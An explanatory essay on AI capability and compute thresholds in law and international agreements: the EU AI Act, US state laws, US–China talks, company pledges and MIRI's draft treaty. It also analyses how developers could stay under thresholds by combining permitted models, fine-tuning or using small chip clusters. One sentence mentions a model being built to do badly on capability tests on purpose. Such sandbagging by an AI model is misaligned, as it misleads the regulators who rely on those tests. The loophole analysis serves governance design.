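# Capability Limits for AI in International Agreements, and Systems Built from Permitted Parts

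## What a capability threshold is and what it has to measure

A capability threshold is the level of capability, set in a law or international agreement, at which the developer of an AI model or system takes on extra duties or has to stop. Most thresholds so far are compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model rather than directly on its ability, on the theory that more computation makes a model more capable. For example, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and stricter obligations follow.

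Usage varies slightly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses "capability threshold" only for thresholds based on what a model can do, and contrasts these with compute thresholds. In the broader sense, a compute threshold is one kind of capability threshold that uses computation as a proxy for ability.

### Models, systems and the stages of training

The kind of AI model these rules address is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer sets the numbers by running examples through the model, with an algorithm adjusting them a little each time to reduce the model's errors.

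The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, divides this into stages. Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computation. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines, for instance by giving it good answers to imitate or rewarding it when its mathematics or code is correct. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to get outputs. One request needs very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed the training computation by several orders of magnitude, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

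Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Models released this way are called "open-weight".

A model is usually one part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. The software around a model that gives it tools, memory or the ability to work through a plan is called a scaffold. These distinctions matter for thresholds because the sources of progress have changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements before January 2025 came largely from bigger pre-training runs, but have since come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The AI Act's numerical threshold predates that shift.

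### The five parts of a threshold

Any threshold has five parts, even if its drafters didn't state them all: a measure, a number, the unit the number applies to, the duty that follows, and a party who checks. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give a similar list for domestic regulators, who they say must decide which risks to counter, which models pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value to set, and what requirements to impose. The list leaves out the checker, presumably because a country already has a regulator. States that sign an international agreement have no such body until they create one.

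**The measure** is the quantity someone checks, such as the number of computing operations, a test score, or money spent. Drafters can also combine measures. A 2024 California bill, later vetoed, covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation and cost more than $100 million.

**The number** is where the line falls on that measure. If it is too low, it covers harmless models, and if it is too high, it misses dangerous ones. It also has to change over time, and Heim and Koessler show that the direction isn't obvious. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the number, but experience may show that models just above the line are harmless, which is a reason to raise it. An agency can decide this within one country, but states may have to negotiate each revision anew.

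**The unit** a threshold applies to can be one training run, a model, a system, a cluster of chips or a whole company. The choice affects what a rule covers. Heim and Koessler note in a footnote that there is no common distinction between a model and a system. They count the weights and source code as the model, and everything beyond that as the system, including calls to other models. On that reading, a rule about models doesn't cover what happens when one model calls another. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting thresholds for chip clusters as well as for models. The cluster threshold applied to anyone who possessed enough hardware, whatever they ran on it.

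**The duty** a threshold triggers may be to report, to test, to seek approval or to stop. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Computation is a crude measure, so in their view it should serve as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and should generally not decide what happens to them afterwards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A treaty that bans training beyond a set amount of computation would use the measure in the way both papers advise against. However, Heim and Koessler accept heavier duties where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced actors. A drafter could also argue that a mistaken ban does less harm than a mistaken permission, but would have to support that claim separately.

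**The party who checks** could be the developer itself, a national authority, the cloud company that rents out the chips, or foreign inspectors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tried to list every publicly disclosed model over the EU's threshold without any inside access, using company announcements, leaderboards and known hardware. It found 33, plus another 22 that it believed were under the threshold but could not confidently rule out. That margin is tolerable for a reporting rule, but 22 is a lot of doubtful cases for a prohibition.

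### Counting computation

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the rate at which it is done. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed.

For language models a simple formula gives the total:

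training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. To learn from the token, it then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, or 4 more operations per parameter. The formula ignores some smaller terms, such as the extra work for long inputs.

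Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under two thirds of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI places a similar real model, Meta's Llama-3 70B, just under 10²⁵ FLOP, and its figures for the Llama-3 family include a model at exactly 6.3 × 10²⁴. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some eighty times as much.

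A second method calculates compute from the hardware used. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act describes both methods, under the names "architecture-based" and "hardware-based". Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 33,000 such chips for a week, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. This method is useful to an inspector because it requires knowing only how many chips ran and for how long, and nothing about the model.

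Where a developer discloses neither, an outsider can work backwards from test scores, but the errors are larger. Epoch AI tried this on models whose true figures it knew and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Llama-3 model at 6.3 × 10²⁴, the method gave 2.0 × 10²⁵, which is twice the EU's threshold, although the model is actually below it.

Pistillo and colleagues note that there is also no agreed standard for which computation to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 per cent more computation, and because many firms may fine-tune the same model, which would make re-measuring each version a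 great burden. But they concede that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. Leaving these improvements out matters more now than it did in 2024, because post-training supplies a growing share of gains in capability.

### Scaling laws, and why computation became the usual measure

The case for counting computation rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by comparing models of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or computation grew, provided that a shortage of either of the others did not limit the improvement.

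The curve is a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is computation, L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. The exponent α is small, so each improvement costs a large multiple of what came before. In the 2020 fit, which left out the floor, α for computation was about 0.05. Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and doubling it by about 3 per cent.

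The curve has no step, so no particular number of operations marks the point where models become dangerous, and any threshold is partly a convention. Small disputes about measurement also matter less than they seem to, because a model 20 per cent over the threshold is barely different from one 20 per cent under it.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which computation correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Pistillo and colleagues speak of "occasional surprising leaps" in what models can do as computation grows. Testing methods may partly explain these leaps. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, a model that gets steadily closer will score zero for a long time and then appear to improve all at once.

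The link between computation and ability also weakens over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats algorithmic progress, the steady fall in the computation needed for a given ability, as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of rule. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training computation about every nine months. If that pace holds, in two and a half years a developer could stay within a fixed threshold and still build a system that would once have needed ten times the permitted computation.

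Regulators still chose training computation, mostly because the alternatives work less well as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before the run begins, when a rule can still change what happens, and already has good commercial reasons to do so. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the data or the model's design. Runs that use more computation also cost more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

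Test scores are closer than training computation to what regulators care about, but testers can't get them until training is at least under way. Scores also depend on how the tester words the questions, and a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A company can pick the tests that suit it, or deliberately build a model that does badly on them. It is harder to keep a capable model under a computation threshold, because a developer who uses less computation with a given training method gets a weaker model.

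### When no part crosses the line

That last argument holds for one model at a time. Suppose an agreement forbids any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an engineering firm has three models, each trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm wants to know why a new alloy cracks. The first model breaks the question into steps, the second proposes explanations, and the third checks these and sends back the ones that fail. An ordinary search tool supplies published measurements. Together, the three models and the search tool answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

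Rules written for single models do not cover this system. They are based on training computation, and putting the parts together involved no training. They also apply to each model separately, and each model is lawful. The three models' combined training computation is about 1.9 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold, but nobody has a duty to add it up. Adding it up would not reliably catch such systems either, because if the firm had used three copies of one model, there would have been only one training run to count.

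*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code, and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to inference, the stage at which a system built from permitted parts does its work. It also calls the proposition that training computation determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is fair if it means that training computation alone does not determine capability. It would be too strong to claim that training computation no longer matters, because a bigger training run with the same methods and scaffold still tends to give a better system. But a system is not necessarily under the threshold just because each of its parts is.

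Capability can end up below a threshold in three quite different ways, and arguments about loopholes often run them together.

A developer who wants a forbidden ability may deliberately evade the threshold by arranging the work so that no counted part is too large. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's complaint that a compute threshold rewards companies for designing models to fall below it without making them any less dangerous. Heim and Koessler reply, in effect, that staying below the threshold makes a model less capable. Who is right depends on whether the developer can recover that ability another way, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to do so: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation for inference.

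Ordinary engineering also produces models that fall below a compute threshold. Companies build small models whether or not a law exists, because they are cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably all fell below 10²⁵ FLOP because they were small. Heim and Koessler call gains in efficiency "natural progress rather than active circumvention", and it would be strange to punish a firm for them.

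The remaining possibility is that nobody planned the capability. A model may turn out to do something its developer never tested for, or parts from several makers may together do something none of them foresaw, because none of them knew how the parts would be combined.

Penalties can deter evasion, but they do little about ordinary engineering, which is better addressed by revising the number or the unit, and nothing about unknown abilities, which only testing and incident reports will reveal. These three cases can look identical to an inspector. A developer may have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay under the threshold, because the budget ran out, or because that size was the cheapest to serve, and an inspector cannot tell which from the parameters alone.

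## What existing accords and laws say

As of early December 2026, none of the main international accords contains a numerical limit on how capable AI may become. Agreements between countries mostly cover other matters, such as how to communicate in an emergency. The numerical thresholds that exist are in EU law and the laws of a few American states. Exceeding one triggers duties to report, test and publish, but does not by itself bar a developer from training or releasing a model.

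### The United States and China

The United States and China reached their present position over three summits in 2026. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

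The channel commits the two governments only to communicate and sets no rules for the AI systems themselves. Some people have likened it to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. California's law on advanced models is more precise. It defines a "critical safety incident" and gives developers 15 days to report one. Without such a definition, neither government could show that the other had failed to report an incident.

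The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI guardrails at the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So it is hard to say what either country would have to do differently. The same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control AI and would not allow it.

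The understanding on military decisions is more specific, though the account of it comes from one side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said in a television interview that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then spoke only of "major" military actions and operations. A drafter would have to choose between these versions. The wider one would cover a drone's choice of route, and the narrower one probably would not.

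On either reading, the understanding restricts a use of AI but does not limit its capability. A state could build a model of any size and comply, as long as a person took part in the decision. Outsiders would also find it difficult to verify compliance, since an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds has, in a sense, taken part.

The closest thing to a numerical limit between the two countries is one that the United States imposes by itself. Its export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese buyers can get, and Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip available to them under licence. The US Commerce Department tightened the rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These controls may well hold back Chinese AI, but China has not agreed to them, and they do not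 limit what American companies build.

### Treaties, declarations and Britain's proposal

One AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, does create legal obligations. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, it can apply the same rules or address the risks by other appropriate means.

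The convention has no numerical threshold, and its scope is poorly suited to one. It doesn't cover national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with the rights it protects. Training a new model is usually research of this kind, so the convention mostly doesn't cover the activity that a capability limit would restrict. One article requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but each party judges for itself which uses are bad enough, and the article concerns uses rather than capabilities.

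Declarations from the international AI summits create no legal duties. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had 28 signatories and focused on safety. The trade publication MeriTalk notes that the later New Delhi Declaration puts more weight on "industry-led voluntary measures". *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), from the commentator's newsletter Moveable Feed, reports that in September 2026 the G20 countries, including China, approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance of AI. If that account is right, the most recent multilateral text on the subject favours flexible governance over fixed limits.

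Britain wants something firmer. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
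3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This is a proposal, so it commits nobody yet, and none of the four includes a number. Negotiators could fairly easily make the second and third measurable, for example with a deadline in hours for reporting incidents and a list of records that the experts may see. The first is much harder to make measurable because it needs a test of whether people can still control a given model. The fourth is more of an aspiration than a rule.

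The "line in the sand" of the title is human control over AI, not a level of capability. Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. A rule against that would have to restrict how developers do their research, which a cap on the size of a training run would do only indirectly. Britain's AI Security Institute may add detail when it publishes proposed international standards, due before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

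Britain also has no statutory threshold to offer as a model. The government is seeking an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of the United States and China. Given what Trump said in Shenzhen, American support for anything beyond the minimum looks doubtful.

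### What companies have pledged

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, staff with the authority to prevent unintended hacking, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

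The September text had no dates. In December the companies and the White House's AI task force added deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but also says the consequences of missing one are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate.

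Anyone with access to the company can check whether it kept promises such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. But the deadlines do not require the auditor to find anything in particular, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the work. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A company could therefore meet every deadline with a model of any capability. The internal standards due in January might include capability thresholds, but each company would choose its own.

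A White House meeting in August 2026 produced an earlier voluntary framework for advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has kept the rulebook private. The rulebook may contain numbers, but outsiders cannot check them or hold anyone to them.

The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on international affairs, published the ten principles on 4 December after further confidential talks. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The principle closest to a capability limit is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" (Thesis9, *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?*, 2026). It doesn't say how much prudence is enough,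 so it would be difficult to break. The vagueness is partly deliberate. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

### The thresholds in law

Legislatures have been more willing to set numerical thresholds. The table includes the main ones in EU and US law, along with a revoked US order that influenced the later ones.

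| Law | Measure and number | Unit | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose AI model | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | In force; duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training computation above 10²⁶ operations; further duties if annual revenue is above $500 million | Model, then company | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; larger companies also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
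| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training computation above 10²⁶ operations; annual revenue above $500 million | Model and company | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Status as a "large frontier developer" | Company | Annual independent audit, starting in 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
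| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations for a model, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data; 10²⁰ operations per second for a chip cluster | Model; chip cluster | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under the EU AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this test unless someone shows otherwise. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that the model is an exception because it does not pose the risks the Act addresses. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

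The presumption now fits the test less well, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until the Commission changes it. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data used about fifty times that much compute, so a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP may now be well behind the most advanced ones. Its developer would have a reasonable case for an exception.

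The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and how many businesses use it. The tools criterion is relevant to systems built from permitted parts, because tools are one way to make a modest model more capable. But each designation would still cover a single model, so in the earlier example of an engineering firm with three models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the Commission would have to find that one of the three met the test by itself.

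California's training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties in the EU but none under SB 53. The Californian count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold, so a company below it has lighter duties than a company above it, even if their models are identical.

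New York's amended law follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* from the payments news site The Paypers (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An outside auditor could at least check a company's own figures for training computation, which regulators otherwise have to take largely on trust.

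President Biden's 2023 executive order set the only hardware threshold in the table, which covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The order also set a lower computation threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models, on the view that less computation was enough to make them dangerous. No federal threshold has replaced those in the order.

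### Duties to report and prohibitions

None of the laws in the table prohibits a model for being too large. New York came closest to banning models on other grounds. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a test based on judging danger rather than on a numerical limit. The amended law drops that clause.

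California does something in between. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise in the framework to withhold a model with some dangerous ability has legal force. But the company chose the threshold and can revise the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Ansari cites a similar criticism of the EU's Act, that it leaves private companies to define the most important risks.

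A reporting threshold and a prohibition can use the same measure and the same number, yet give a developer very different reasons to stay below it. Suppose a company can train either a model just under the threshold or a larger one that would earn it an extra $2 billion, and that the reporting and testing duties cost $20 million. Under a reporting rule, the company trains the larger model and pays the $20 million. Finding a way to get the same abilities while staying under the threshold is only worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the law forbids the larger model, the company could spend almost $2 billion on a workaround that recovers the full $2 billion and still profit.

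More generally, the most a company should be willing to pay for a complete workaround is the cost of the duty or the value of being over the threshold, whichever is smaller. Under a prohibition, the company can't stay over the threshold by paying to comply, so the limit is the value of being over it. The figures above are invented, but the gap between the two amounts is probably large for the leading developers.

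Sandra Wachter complains that compute thresholds reward avoidance. The reward is fairly small for the thresholds now in law. Epoch AI counted 33 models over the EU's threshold, which suggests that companies are not trying hard to stay under it, although developers trained some of those models before the duties applied. The complaint would be much more serious against a treaty that banned models over a threshold.

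A reporting duty can be a bigger burden than it looks, though. Testing may delay a release, and a few weeks can matter a lot when competitors bring out new models every few months. A published risk assessment may also become evidence in a lawsuit. If a model would be only slightly over the threshold, and hardly better for it, the company might reasonably make it smaller. So reporting rules probably cause some avoidance too, mostly for models near the threshold.

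Regulators also learn more from a reporting threshold than from a ban. When companies cross a reporting threshold, their reports show the regulator what the most capable models can do, and the regulator can use this to adjust the threshold. If a ban works, nobody crosses it, and developers build the models of most interest just below the limit, where no reports are required unless the rule sets another threshold. Disputes over how to count computation are also more serious under a ban. A developer who is unsure whether to include the computation used to generate training data can report the model under a reporting rule, but under a ban the answer may determine whether the model can be built at all.

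A domestic regulator usually has no stake in a company's success at avoiding the rules, but a government bound by a treaty may benefit when one of its own companies finds a workaround, especially if it suspects that a rival state is doing the same. National authorities would then have a reason not to look hard for workarounds, which is an argument for foreign or international inspectors.

Drafters can combine two thresholds, requiring reports above the lower one and forbidding training above the higher one, so that inspectors can see the models that cluster just below the ban. This makes workarounds easier to notice, but companies that find them still benefit just as much.

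## How draft treaties set a limit on training

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would forbid training AI above a set amount of computation. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

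The draft mainly restricts training, because a trained model is hard to take back. Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft, points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

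### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and those limits need approval and monitoring. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities.

These limits are low. MIRI's ban would begin at a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's reporting duties, and a hundredth of the computation that triggers California's. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $700,000 by Heim and Koessler's figures, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the few well-resourced developers for whom Heim and Koessler accept heavier duties.

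A government that wants approval for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, a new international agency. The agency's staff get supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so a British university planning a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official. The agency can also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

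Companies would probably object most to opening their code and data to a rival country. The draft requires access logs and bars inspectors from taking away storage devices or data, but inspectors could still remember a clever method they had read.

The inspectors also check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, the "AI Technique Whitelist". The list is meant to stop developers from getting more ability out of each operation, which a limit on computation does not prevent. An unfamiliar method in the code would also suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Nobody checks the methods used in runs below 10²² operations.

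The agency can grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ under the agency's supervision, and the draft sets no upper limit for it. The exemptions let some useful work continue despite the ban, but they also make the developer's stated purpose important. A large model trained for medicine may also learn a lot about other subjects, and the agency would have to judge how much of that to allow.

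Outside these exemptions, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what the developer intended or what the model can do.

### What counts as one training run

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and self-play, in which a model practises against itself. Running a finished model for longer or giving it better prompts doesn't count as a training run, because the parameters stay the same.

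Post-training means any training run after a model's pre-training, as well as any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Without the second part, a developer could call further training of an old model "more pre-training" and use up to 10²⁴ FLOP instead of the 10²³ FLOP allowed for post-training.

The 10²³ limit is less clear for new models. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that it is meant for models older than the agreement, but the article applies to any post-training run. Read literally, it would allow a new model 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and then at most 10²³ in each later run.

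The draft doesn't add successive training runs together. Suppose a developer trains an old model for 9 × 10²² FLOP and later trains it for another 9 × 10²². The total is 1.8 × 10²³, nearly twice the limit, but neither run exceeds it. This is probably an oversight, since the commentary describes the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI". Runs this large need approval, so inspectors would see the second request and could refuse it. But developers don't have to report runs below 10²², and a hundred runs just under that size would total about 10²⁴.

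The drafters could fix this by counting all the computation that has gone into a model's parameters since the agreement began. The EU's threshold is already cumulative, and California's count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Open-weight models would be difficult to cover because anyone can download one and train it further, often without knowing how much training earlier users had added. Somebody would have to keep a record of that training, to be passed on with the model.

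The draft defines more carefully how to count an operation. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8) as on 16-bit ones. The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve the official total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

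### From operations to chips

To make the limit on operations enforceable, the draft ties it to hardware. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must keep the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring. Smaller sets of chips are exempt if their owners don't network them into a larger set.

The arithmetic behind the number 16 is simple. One H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that:

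16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At this rate, the owner of an undeclared set of chips could pass the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

The table gives the times for other numbers of chips under the same assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate the times for 10²² and 10²⁴, and the times for 10²³ follow from those.

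| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Sixteen H100s can reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so the hardware rule helps enforce the ban on large new models much more than the ban on retraining old ones. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company could afford. Scher and colleagues suggest that the hardware limit might have to come down to 8 H100s, but 8 chips would still reach the post-training limit in about five months.

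A much lower hardware limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but that finding sets of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They set the limit at 16 chips partly for this reason, and partly because very few individuals own that many. The 1963 test ban treaty made a similar compromise when it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

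### The reasons for the numbers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They describe their figures as best guesses. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, so they prefer to risk setting it too low.

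The drafters proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. The drafters expected models trained within the limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted to leave some room for those methods to improve.

The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't realistically stop people from running those models, but it might stop them from making large changes to them. The lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless.

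Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply, which shows that states have accepted limits below what they already had. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "excessively powerful". Scher and colleagues say the precedents show that such rules are feasible, but don't show that they would work for AI.

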